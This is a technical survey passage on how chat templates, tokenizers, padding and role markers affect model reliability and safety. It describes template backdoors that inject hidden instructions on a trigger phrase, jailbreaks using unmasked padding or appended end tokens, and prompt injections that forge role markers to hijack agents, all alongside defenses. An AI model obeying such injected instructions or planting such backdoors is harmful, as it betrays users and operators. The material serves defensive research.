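The best-documented case involves the opposite error, a missing assistant turn. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that is good at calling tools. On Moonshot's own test of 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls through Moonshot's interface but only 218 through vLLM.

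The engineer then rendered the prompts outside vLLM and sent them to its raw completion interface. Most of the failures disappeared, so the cause had to be the way vLLM used the template. As a security precaution, vLLM passed a template function only the settings that the function explicitly declared. Kimi's function accepted the setting that opens the assistant's turn but didn't declare it, so vLLM dropped the setting and gave no error. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and the model continued the text instead of answering.

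Two smaller faults remained. When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM converted it into a list, and the template printed the list's programming notation into the prompt. When the history contained tool calls labelled in another system's style, the model sometimes copied that style, which vLLM could not read. Moonshot's own interface avoids this by relabelling old calls before passing them to the model. Sending the same message list to Moonshot's interface and to a vLLM server may therefore give the model different tokens, even if both use the same template.

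After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about a thousand (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). More than 300 calls were still invalid, some because they used tools that appeared earlier in the conversation but were not available in the current request. Moonshot's service blocks such calls by restricting which tokens the model can produce. The test counts them as formatting errors, but calling an unavailable tool is arguably also a safety problem when an agent acts on real systems.

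The engineer did not measure refusals, but they may have weakened, because the missing tokens belong to the template region, and refusals in other chat models partly depend on that region.

### Developers' tests of hosting companies

Faults like these are difficult for customers to see when another company runs the model. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot explained that Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosting companies and that customers had no easy way to check, so it published the test that the vLLM engineer used. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation of a program that includes the test, describes how it works. The test sends a fixed set of conversations to a host, then checks the tool calls and the reason each answer ended against results from Moonshot's own service.

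Moonshot expanded the test when it released Kimi K2.6. According to *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many complaints about poor scores turned out to come from wrong sampling settings. But large differences between hosts and the official service also appeared on one benchmark, and the company found them to be widespread when it tested more hosts. The new version has six parts:

- a check that the host enforces the required sampling settings, which it must pass before the others start
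- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a broader test of image input
- competition mathematics with long answers, which exposes memory faults and losses from compressed weights
- tool calls
- software engineering tasks, which Moonshot has not released because they depend on its own test environment

The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot gives hosts early access to new models and plans to publish their results, which gives hosts a reason to fix the problems the run reveals.

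None of the six parts includes harmful requests, so a host whose template weakens refusals but leaves mathematics and tool use intact could pass them all. A few hundred short requests that the official service refuses would add little to the 15 hours of computing, and the comparison would work the same way.

### Faults that leave the template intact

A correct prompt does not guarantee correct behavior. In August and September 2025, three faults that did not involve a template reduced the quality of Claude's answers, according to Anthropic's account as reported by InfoQ (2025). A routing error connected with the context window affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips corrupted the output of three models for periods of four to nine days. A compiler fault in the step that selects the most probable next tokens affected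 Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Users noticed the faults first. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Five days before Anthropic published its explanation, it was still adding an affected model to its public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). A comparison of input tokens could have passed throughout the incident, so finding such faults requires comparing the model's outputs across servers.

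A second group of faults, in spring 2026, did change what the model read in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat on every later turn. Claude kept working but increasingly lost its record of why it had chosen its actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

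The error passed human and AI code reviews and several kinds of automated tests. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, so a token comparison limited to fresh conversations would also have missed it. An unrelated change to the display hid the error in most of the company's own use, and confirming the cause took over a week.

In April, Anthropic added a line limiting message length to Claude Code's system prompt, after several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The company later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic withdrew the line. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model after every change to that prompt.

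### Tampered template files

The differences so far have been accidents, but someone can also change a template deliberately. Most chat templates are small programs, written in the Jinja language, that the server runs for every request. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker edits the template and redistributes the model with its weights unchanged.

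GGUF is a format that packs a model's weights, tokenizer and chat template into one file. Volunteers make many of these files from the original developers' releases. In April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates, perhaps few enough for a platform to review them all.

The altered templates added a hidden instruction to the prompt when the user's message contained a certain everyday phrase. Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on the original and altered templates, with and without the phrase. The first experiment used 500 factual questions for each combination.

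| Measure | Phrase absent or template unaltered | Altered template with phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of the families | about 90% | 15% |
| Answers containing the attacker's visible link | 0% | about 90% |
| Agent tasks hijacked, Mistral-8B | at most 0.8% | 61% |
| Agent tasks hijacked, GPT-OSS-20B | at most 0.8% | 69% |
| Agent tasks hijacked, Qwen3-8B | at most 0.8% | 19% |

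(The agent results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks.)

The wrong answers were fluent and plausible, so users would have had little reason to suspect them. Changing the serving program did not help either. When the researchers repeated the tests with three models on four programs, success rates differed by less than 5% on average.

This study measured real damage to security, which had not been measured in the accidents. It looked at false answers, unwanted links and hijacked tools rather than refusals. But the hidden text can contain any instruction, and the model receives it in the same place as the operator's own instructions.

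Common protections miss the attack. Filters on user messages or retrieved documents don't check the added instruction, because it enters through the template. Running the template in a sandbox stops it from executing harmful code on the server, but not from writing text into the prompt. Hugging Face's security scan flagged nothing in the altered file that Fogel and colleagues documented. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, but neither company had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

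The simplest defense is to extract the template from a downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one in the original developer's repository, which reveals any added lines. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale because many organizations edit templates for legitimate reasons, and each edit would trigger an alert. Automatic scanners could look for suspicious patterns instead, but an attacker who expects a scanner can disguise the code.

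False alarms are easier for a single operator to avoid. The operator reviews the template once, including any local edits, and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The server then refuses to load a template with a different hash. This protects against later changes, but not against anything the reviewer missed in the first copy.

A token comparison can't replace the hash. If T is the original template and T′ the altered one, then

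T′(m) = T(m)

for every conversation m that lacks the phrase. A test set in which the phrase never occurs produces identical tokens, however many conversations it contains.

Operators can also use the template's position to improve safety. In a small test with one model per family, Fogel and colleagues wrote safety instructions into the template and combined them with a safety prompt. Refusals of jailbreak attempts rose by 12.5% on average, and the models still answered all the harmless questions.

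### Comparing the tokens one by one

For accidental differences, the most direct test is to compare the server's tokens with those from training. Let t₁ … tₙ be the tokens that the training code produces up to the start of the answer, and s₁ … sₖ the tokens that the server gives the model for the same messages. The test passes if

n = k and tᵢ = sᵢ for every i

and otherwise reports the first position where they differ.

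Comparing text is not enough, as a hypothetical fault in Qwen3 shows. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3's prompt ends with an empty reasoning block, in which a double line break follows each of the two reasoning markers. The tokenizer has one token for a double line break (271) and another for a single one (198). Suppose that the training code tokenizes the whole text at once, while the server tokenizes each line break separately and joins the numbers. For the message "How are you?", the first twelve tokens are the same as before, and then the sequences part:

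| Position | Training | Server |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 198 | 198 |
| 13 | 151667 (reasoning opens) | 151667 (reasoning opens) |
| 14 | 271 | **198** |
| 15 | 151668 (reasoning closes) | **198** |
| 16 | 271 | **151668** (reasoning closes) |
| 17 | first token of the answer | **198** |
| 18 | | **198** |
| 19 | | first token of the answer |

Both sequences decode to the same text. If an engineer copies that text from a log and tokenizes it again, both versions will contain token 271, so the fault is visible only in the token IDs that the model received. Whether this change would affect refusals is an open question, but it comes immediately before the answer, where a single stray space was enough to undo refusals in several older models.

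The complete procedure takes little work once it is automated:

1. Save a fixed set of conversations as message lists. It should cover the situations that caused trouble above: several turns, an empty message, earlier tool calls, each reasoning setting and a session resumed after a pause. Some should contain harmful requests. If the template inserts the date, both sides need the same one.
2. Render the set with the code from the training run and store the token numbers. The template on the model's public page may not be the right reference, because training may have used a patched version or a template copied from another model, for which Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* documents a function.
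3. Send the same message lists to the production server and record the tokens it passes to the model. Some servers can return them with the answer. The test has to run on the server itself, because serving programs have their own implementations of Jinja, as Fogel and colleagues point out, and could render the same file differently.
4. Compare the two lists position by position and investigate any difference, even one that looks harmless.
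5. Pin the versions of the tokenizer and template, so that an update can't replace them unnoticed, and store the template's hash.
6. Repeat the comparison after every update to the model files, the server software or the system prompt. Generate a few answers as well, always choosing the most probable token, to check that the model stops where it should and still refuses.

Raschka recommends rendering conversations with a single function for training, evaluation and serving, which prevents many of these differences. Where that is impossible, some libraries include code to compare the token IDs. Chat Bricks' *Verification & correctness*, for example, has code that requires its token IDs to equal those of the Hugging Face tokenizer. The code turns off the automatic start token so that the test doesn't introduce a duplicate.

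Customers of a hosting company often can't get the token numbers, but many services report how many tokens a prompt contained. In the ChatML example from the first section, the message "How are you?" should count as twelve. A count of thirteen suggests an extra start token, and nine suggests that the opening of the assistant's turn is missing. The count can't show when one token has replaced another, as with the bracket in Llama-2's marker, and it can be off because some services add their own tokens. It is still worth checking because it takes only one short request.

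## Padding and attention masks

When a program processes several prompts together, it often pads the shorter ones with extra tokens. If the attention mask is missing or wrong, the model treats this padding as part of the conversation, even when every prompt was built correctly. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered most of the harmful requests when 128 unmasked padding tokens preceded them. Many serving programs now batch prompts without padding, so this fault mainly affects scripts that call a model directly.

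### Left and right padding

A padded batch is a table of token numbers with one row per prompt, so every row must have the same length. Suppose one prompt has five tokens, a₁ to a₅, and another has nine, b₁ to b₉. The shorter prompt needs four padding tokens (P), which can go before or after the prompt.

| Row | Tokens | Attention mask | Position numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt | b₁ b₂ b₃ b₄ b₅ b₆ b₇ b₈ b₉ | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
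| Short prompt, padded left | P P P P a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ a₅ | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 2 3 4 |
| Short prompt, padded right | a₁ a₂ a₃ a₄ a₅ P P P P | 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 2 3 4 4 4 4 4 |

The position numbers give the model the order of the tokens. The developer atbolsh, in *Bug Report*, uses the same rule as Hugging Face's Transformers library, which derives them from the mask m:

pᵢ = max(0, m₁ + … + mᵢ − 1)

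With left padding, a₁ therefore has position 0, just as it would if the prompt were alone.

A left-to-right model predicts each new token at the end of the text so far, and Transformers reads that prediction from the last column of every row. With left padding, the last column holds a₅ and b₉, the final tokens of the two prompts. With right padding, the short row ends in P, so the model predicts what follows a padding token. The mask doesn't solve this, because it stops the model from attending back to the padding but the prediction still starts from the padding token's own vector.

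Hugging Face's *Text generation* gives an example in which Mistral-7B receives the prompts "1, 2, 3" and "A, B, C, D, E" in one batch. The model continued the first prompt with 4, 5 and 6 when the padding was on the left, but with a long string of threes when it was on the right. In a chat prompt, right padding would come between the template region and the answer, where refusals seem to be most sensitive to format. However, this example tests only output quality.

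Right padding is normal in training. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, reproduced an early OpenAI experiment in which models learned from human preferences to summarise posts. They padded complete examples on the right for training, but padded prompts on the left when the model had to write the summary. Padding after the answer can't affect it in training, because the answer is already there and each token can draw only on earlier ones. A developer who reuses the training settings to generate answers in batches will pad the prompts on the wrong side.

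### How padding goes wrong

It is easy to pad on the wrong side because tokenizers in the Transformers library pad on the right by default. According to SemanticDiff's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*, a 2026 change made the library's text-generation pipeline switch to left padding automatically and fixed a false right-padding warning for Qwen3 and other models. Some released models also have the wrong setting. In *Left side padding* (asarvazyan), a user proposed correcting the setting for one model so that it would work in batches.

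A missing mask is harder to notice. Hugging Face's *Troubleshoot* demonstrates this with BERT, an older model used here to give each text two scores. A one-token text scored −0.1008 and −0.4061. Adding five padding tokens without a mask changed the scores to 0.1317 and −0.1683, and the program gave no error. Adding the correct mask restored the original scores.

The Transformers library does not always build the attention mask itself, because some models have no padding token and some users want the model to read the padding. It also can't infer the mask when the padding and end tokens have the same ID, so it prints a warning. In *Warning while inference*, bh4 reports getting this warning even though the output "seems to be okay". This is expected for a single prompt without padding, since the correct mask is all ones, but the same code becomes unsafe when it receives padded batches.

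Using the same token for padding and for the end of an answer causes a different fault in training. Training code commonly excludes padding from the loss by ignoring every token with the padding ID. If the end token has the same ID, the code ignores it too, and the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues report that models trained this way often continued their summaries without stopping. They recommend a separate padding token, and their final models learned to end every summary.

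Sharing a token between padding and another purpose does harm when that token also ends the answer. In Qwen's format, the reply "I'm good" and its end-of-turn token are encoded as 40 2776 1661 151645. Padding with 151645 masks the end-of-turn token out of the loss, while padding with the end-of-document token, 151643, keeps it in. Before training, a developer can check that each answer's end token still counts toward the loss.

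Using the same token for padding and for the end of the text can also affect preference training. Huang and colleagues' reward model takes its score from the end token, which the code finds by looking for the first padding token and going back one place. If the two tokens were the same, the search would stop at the end token and return the score of the token before it. In one of their examples, it would return the question mark's score of 0.24 instead of the end token's 0.65. The error could be large, because most earlier tokens in the answers had negative scores.

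### Unmasked padding and refusals

In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025), Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues simulated a missing mask in ten chat models (four Llama, two Gemma and four Qwen). They placed 0 to 128 padding tokens before each prompt and set the mask so that the model read them all.

First they measured how far the padding moved the models' hidden states. For a set D of 128 ordinary prompts and a model with L layers, the similarity with k padding tokens is

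δₖ = (1 ÷ |D|) · Σₓ (1 ÷ L) · Σₗ cos(xˡ, xₖˡ)

where xˡ is the hidden state for prompt x at layer l, and xₖˡ is the same state with padding. A value of 1 means that the directions are unchanged. The similarity fell most for both Llama-2 models and for the smallest model in each of the two Qwen generations. The Gemma models barely changed. The refusal direction shifted in much the same pattern.

Answer quality, measured on 128 questions, followed a similar pattern. It dropped sharply with four or more padding tokens for both Llama-2 models and Qwen-1.8B, while Gemma's answers stayed good and sometimes scored slightly higher. When asked whether it was human, Llama-2-7B answered normally with up to four padding tokens, returned nothing with eight, and produced meaningless fragments with sixteen or more.

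The safety test covered only one model, Llama-3.1-8B, and used 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The model mostly refused with fewer than 32 padding tokens. With 128, the attack succeeded on 155 requests (77.5%). When asked for hate mail to a public figure, the model still refused with 64 padding tokens but wrote a coherent letter with 128.

A rate that high is unlikely to be judge error, but we can't tell from one model how common the problem is. Gemma's stability in the other tests is some reason to expect that its refusals would hold, but Himelstein and colleagues did not test this. The same Llama model's answers to questions about social stereotypes also changed as the padding grew, becoming less biased in some categories and more biased in others. No amount of padding made everything worse at once, so this kind of fault might not show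 up in a general quality score.

Padding of 128 tokens is realistic, because a short request gets that much whenever it shares a batch with a prompt about a hundred words longer. If the mask is missing, whether the model refuses could depend on what other users send at the same moment, which would make the fault very hard to reproduce.

### End tokens after the request

A user may be able to cause a similar disturbance on purpose. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attack Against Large Language Models through Silent Tokens*, added end tokens after harmful requests:

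x′ = x ⊕ e ⊕ … ⊕ e

where e is the model's end-of-sequence token. They tried 1 to 19 copies on each of 128 AdvBench requests and counted a success if any number worked. An answer had to pass both phrase matching and a check by ChatGPT, a combination that was right in 92% of the cases they inspected by hand.

| Model | Request alone | With end tokens, best of 19 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 9.4% |
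| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| MPT-7B | 5.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0% | 10.9% |
| Tulu-2-7B | 0.8% | 68.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0% | 71.1% |

Nineteen tries could account for some of these increases. If each try had an independent 1.6% chance of success, as for Gemma without end tokens, 19 tries would succeed about 26% of the time, more than the 12.5% in the table. By this rough comparison, only Tulu and Vicuna show increases clearly larger than repeated tries would explain. Better evidence for Llama-2 comes from GCG, an attack that searches for a string of text that defeats refusals. Adding ten end tokens raised its success rate by more than 30 points for both Llama-2 models, with the same limit of 500 search steps.

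Yu and colleagues attribute the effect to a boundary in the model's hidden states between requests it refuses and requests it answers. They compared 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differed in only a few words. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, the harmful and harmless requests were mixed together in the base models but clearly separated in the chat models. End tokens moved both kinds of request toward the boundary, and some harmful ones crossed it.

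On this account, the end token's representation lies near the boundary, so more copies don't always help the attacker. In one case, five end tokens worked and six failed. The tokens also received little attention in the one attention head that Yu and colleagues examined, which may be why the model still answers the original question instead of changing the subject. The pictures support the general idea, but they compress thousands of dimensions into two and don't establish that crossing the boundary causes the answer.

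When Yu and colleagues combined different tokens with GPTFuzzer on Gemma-2B, end tokens helped the attack most, start tokens helped somewhat, and padding tokens made it less successful. That fits Gemma's stability in Himelstein and colleagues' tests. However, if a model's end token also serves as padding, a missing mask would expose the model to end tokens, though before the request instead of after it.

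### The accident and the attack

The two problems need separate defenses. In the accident, the server adds the tokens after any filter on the user's text has run, and a correct mask solves the problem. In the attack, the extra tokens are part of the user's message, so the model still attends to them when the mask is correct. The server has to filter them out, or the developer has to train the model to refuse despite them.

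The accident is unlikely in the main serving programs. Gordic explains in *Inside vLLM* that vLLM joins all requests into one long sequence and uses position numbers and masks to keep each request to its own tokens. Its method, called continuous batching, adds and removes requests while running, so it doesn't have to pad them to a common length. BentoML lists SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, LMDeploy and Hugging Face's TGI as also supporting this method.

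Some padding remains even there. According to Hugging Face's *Continuous batching*, the library's version rounds lengths up to fixed intervals so that the GPU can replay recorded sequences of operations. Application developers don't handle this padding, so they can't forget to mask it, but the serving program could still contain a bug.

The accident is more plausible in code that calls the Transformers library directly, including research scripts, small internal services and many safety evaluations. The library needs padded inputs, according to PyTorch's documentation. Himelstein and colleagues describe masking errors as a recurring problem in production, but they cite only two forum threads as examples, so the frequency is unknown. In an evaluation, the error could make a safe model look unsafe, or make it produce nonsense that phrase matching counts as harmful.

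The attack is possible wherever a caller can insert an end token into a message. In 2024 Yu and colleagues expected commercial providers to block it, since OpenAI reportedly filtered such tokens in ChatGPT's web interface. The published version of their paper, *Mind the Inconspicuous* (2025), reports that the OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen APIs did not filter them. It also extends the tests to 16 open models and eight existing attacks. Inserting the token does not guarantee success, as the results for Llama-2-13B show. Providers may also have added filters since.

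### Comparing a prompt alone and in a batch

A simple test catches most padding errors at serving time. A developer runs a prompt alone, runs it again in a batch with longer prompts, and compares the model's predictions for the first token of the answer. If z(v) is the logit, or raw score, of token v when the prompt is alone, and z′(v) is its logit in the batch, the quantity to check is

Δ = maxᵥ |z′(v) − z(v)|

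Even a correct program won't usually give exactly zero. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which a computer evaluates as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Batch size affects how the GPU groups its additions, so the same prompt can produce slightly different logits when the server is busy.

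In 2026 atbolsh used this test on Gemma 4 12B and found a fault that Google then reproduced. The prompt had 282 tokens, including an image. The padding was on the left, and the mask and position numbers were correct.

| Padding tokens | Total length | Largest logit difference | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 288 | 0.50 | unchanged |
| 7 | 289 | 40.19 | changed to an audio marker |
| 8 | 290 | 0.53 | unchanged |

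The other ten amounts of padding gave differences between 0.4 and 0.7. The failure occurred only when the total length was one more than a multiple of 32, and prompts without images were unaffected. In normal use, the model described the colours in the picture in a fragment instead of a full sentence, which looked like ordinary variation between answers.

The case suggests that the test should cover at least 32 consecutive padding lengths, since a few arbitrary ones could easily miss such a fault. It should also cover a much larger length, such as 128, where Llama-3.1's refusals failed. Models that accept images need to be tested on prompts with images. The prompts should also include harmful requests, and the test should compare full answers as well as first tokens.

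To choose a tolerance, the developer can run prompts of equal length in batches of different sizes. These prompts need no padding, so any difference comes from rounding. In atbolsh's setup, a limit of about 1 separated rounding from the fault. Comparing only the generated text is less reliable because "I" and "The" were tied as the most probable first word of Gemma's answer, so rounding could change the whole sentence even if the padding was correct.

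Rounding can also affect refusals. A change of 0.5 in one logit multiplies that token's odds against another by about 1.6, enough to change the outcome when the model was almost equally likely to refuse or answer. A developer who wants a stricter test can use SGLang's deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that this mode uses GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, so the developer can set the tolerance much lower.

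## Keeping role markers out of untrusted text

Web pages, emails and tool results can contain the characters of a role marker. If the server's tokenizer turns those characters into special tokens, they look like a real change of speaker, and the model becomes much more likely to obey instructions hidden in the text. In tests on four model families, encoding the same characters as ordinary subwords lowered attack success by 39 to 66 percentage points for three of them. The usual tokenizer option for doing this often misses the markers around tool results, and it can't stop attacks that don't use role markers.

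### One string, two encodings

Prompt injection means hiding an instruction in material that the model should only process, such as a document it has to summarise. The attacker only needs to control a page that an agent will read, whereas a caller who replaces the whole template needs access to the server.

Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, reports a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. A tokenizer setting determines whether a typed marker becomes a special token or ordinary subwords, as the Qwen example in the first section showed.

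Hugging Face's tokenizer software turns a role marker typed into text into a special token by default, according to its reference page, *Tokenizer*. Willison expected the software's template function to handle the problem, but wanted confirmation. But when Yang, Jang and Lim (2026) checked 256 popular chat tokenizers in *Nameless Tokenization*, they found that a marker typed into a user message could become a special token in all of them, and that in 99.6% this happened even through the template function.

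### ChatInject

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2026) measured how much forged role markers help an attacker. Their baseline was a plain-text injection, a tool result containing an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, followed by a malicious request. The ChatInject version puts the same words inside the model's own chat template, so that the instruction appears to come from the system and the request from the user.

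They used two benchmarks. InjecAgent gives an agent one poisoned tool result and checks whether it carries out the attacker's instruction. AgentDojo, which Fogel and colleagues also used, runs complete tasks and also records whether the agent finishes the user's task. Averaged over six open-weight models, forged templates raised attack success from 15.13% to 45.90% on InjecAgent and from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. The table shows the AgentDojo results for each model.

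| Model | Attack success, plain text | Attack success, forged template | User's task done, plain text | User's task done, forged template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 17.5% | 54.8% | 50.9% | 28.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.3% | 51.4% | 19.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 1.0% | 17.2% | 16.5% | 15.9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 20.3% | 78.4% | 67.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5.9% | 29.3% | 71.5% | 35.0% |
| Grok-2 | 6.1% | 19.3% | 41.7% | 29.8% |

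GPT-OSS ignores nearly every plain-text injection but is still vulnerable to this attack. Grok-2's rate hardly changed on InjecAgent (16.5% to 17.7%), which Chang and colleagues attribute to the weak role markers in its template. But its rate tripled on AgentDojo, so weak role markers can't be the whole explanation.

In a second variant, the tool result contains an invented conversation in which the assistant gradually agrees to the request. These conversations succeeded on about 8% of InjecAgent cases when written as plain text and on 52.33% when written with forged markers.

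An attacker doesn't always need the right template. GPT-4o's template is secret, but the success rate of attacks on it in AgentDojo rose from 6.4% to 40.1% when the injection used GPT-OSS's template. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose from 8.2% to at most 10.3%.

In most of these comparisons, the forged template adds both new text and new special tokens. An operator needs to know which of the two matters, because the server controls only the tokens.

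### Same text, different tokens

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* by wrapping injections from InjecAgent in forged turns and encoding each one in several ways.

| Version | Text | Encoding of the forged markers |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | forged template | special tokens |
| Split | identical | ordinary subwords |
| Matched | identical | special tokens, with extra tokens elsewhere |
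| Plain | role labels in ordinary words | no markers |

The first three versions decode to the same bytes, so you can't tell them apart in a log that stores only text. In Qwen3, for example, the twelve-character marker that opens a turn can become either one token or six.

The matched version is a control. Splitting the markers removes the special tokens, but it also makes the prompt 7 to 33 tokens longer, and the extra length might weaken the attack by itself. In the matched version, the researchers therefore kept the special tokens and split ordinary words near the start of the tool result until the prompt was just as long. The effect of the special tokens is then

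Δ = ASR(matched) − ASR(split)

where ASR is the attack success rate. An attack counted as successful if the model's next output called the attacker's tool. Zhan and colleagues ran 400 cases of each attack type three to five times, because rounding makes results vary between runs, and accepted a gap only if it was statistically significant in every run.

| Model | Attack type | Plain | Split | Matched | Reserved | Δ (points) |
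|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | data theft | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | data theft | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | data theft | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
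| Qwen3-8B | direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | data theft | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

The extra tokens made almost no difference, since the matched version always stayed within 1.7 points of the reserved version. For Llama-3.1 and Seed-OSS, an attacker whose markers are tokenized as subwords does worse than one who uses none.

Qwen3-8B is the exception. Its split markers still worked far better than plain text, so the model must have recognised the forged turn from the characters. Capitalising the first letter of each marker, with the number of tokens unchanged, lowered the attack's success rate by 39 points on Qwen3-8B and changed it by less than 10 points in either direction on the other models.

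Qwen3 seems to recognize split markers during its reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues switched reasoning off, the success rate of injections with split markers fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, while injections with special tokens became slightly more effective. The gap between the two widened from 8.1 to 49.8 points. A single success rate for a model can therefore mislead an operator who offers it both with and without reasoning. The gap also depends on the forged text. With one alternative block of forged turns, Qwen3-8B followed about 94% of the injections however the markers were encoded, and with another the gap was 18.8 points.

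### How special tokens gain their influence

Zhan and colleagues next tested whether the effect comes from the special token's learned vector. They replaced only the vectors at the positions of the forged markers, keeping the prompt's length and other tokens the same. On Llama-3.1, using the average of the marker's subword vectors reduced attack success from 98.2% to 58.4%. Using the vector of an unrelated special token, which marks calls to built-in tools, reduced it only to 96.1%. So the attack can work without the exact marker, but an average of its subword vectors is a poor replacement.

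To find out where this preference comes from, they compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Base models don't end their turns, so the researchers could not count successful attacks. Instead they started a tool call for the model and measured how strongly it favoured the attacker's tool over the user's:

g = z(attacker's tool) − z(user's tool)

where z is the raw score of the first token of each tool's name. The table shows g with special tokens (matched) minus g with subwords (split), averaged over 200 cases.

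| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning strengthened the preference for special tokens in every pair of base and instruction-tuned models, and none of the base models clearly preferred them. Zhan and colleagues suggest that this happens because special tokens appear only at real turn boundaries during instruction tuning, so their vectors come to signal that a new instruction follows. The preference is hard to avoid without changing the data, because the same training teaches the model to follow its users.

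In an earlier experiment, Deng and colleagues split the role markers into single characters on Qwen3-8B, and the probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. Zhan and colleagues repeated this measurement on their own cases and found a similarly small drop, from 99.998% to 99.860%. Yet splitting the markers this way reduced completed attacks on that model by 54 points.

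Their explanation is that the probability was too close to 100% to show a difference. On Llama-3.1, where it started at 95.5%, it fell by 40 points. The measurement in their repetition also starts after a tool call has been opened and compares only the available tools, so it misses cases where the model makes no call. This omission may be important because, with reasoning switched off, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers without a tool call rose from 25% to 64% under split markers.

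### Encoding untrusted text as subwords

The most direct defence is an encoder that can't turn untrusted text into special tokens. If C is the set of special tokens used by the template, and E(t) is the set of tokens the server produces from an untrusted text t, Yang and colleagues state the requirement as

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every t

which means that the two sets never share a token.

The usual approach to keeping role markers out of untrusted text is to turn on `split_special_tokens`, a tokenizer setting that encodes special tokens as subwords. The setting affects only tokens flagged as special in the tokenizer's files. Developers often add the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning without that flag, so the tokenizer keeps them whole even when the setting is on, and it raises no error.

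Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which cover 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. Qwen3, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2 are affected, while Llama-3.1 and GPT-OSS are not. Yang and colleagues got a similar result in a separate audit, where 56.6% of tokenizers still produced at least one of the template's control tokens from user text with the setting on.

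The missed markers surround tool results, where an agent receives most of its untrusted text. When Zhan and colleagues forged a tool result using only unflagged markers, the special tokens raised attack success by 9.4 to 19.9 points on the four models they tested. This attack was 18 to 51 points weaker than a forged system turn, but the setting does not block it.

Both groups built encoders that close the gap without retraining the model. The server encodes the template and the untrusted text separately. For the untrusted text, it uses a copy of the tokenizer without the table that matches marker strings to special tokens, so the characters reach the model unchanged but only as subwords.

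Such an encoder is easy to get wrong. Zhan and colleagues found that calling the underlying byte pair encoding directly works on the markers but drops leading spaces, loses some accents and returns nothing for emoji. For Kimi-K2, the encoder also has to explicitly exclude the token numbers of five tool markers, because they are in the base vocabulary and removing the table has no effect on them.

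The correct version changed no tokens in 545 ordinary tool outputs from AgentDojo. Agents completed 69.0% of harmless tasks with it and 64.9% without it. This difference could be chance, and the test was too small to rule out a loss of several points. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, it reduced attack success on Llama-3.1 from 22.5% to 6.7%, while the share of user tasks completed under attack stayed about the same (26.6% and 24.0%).

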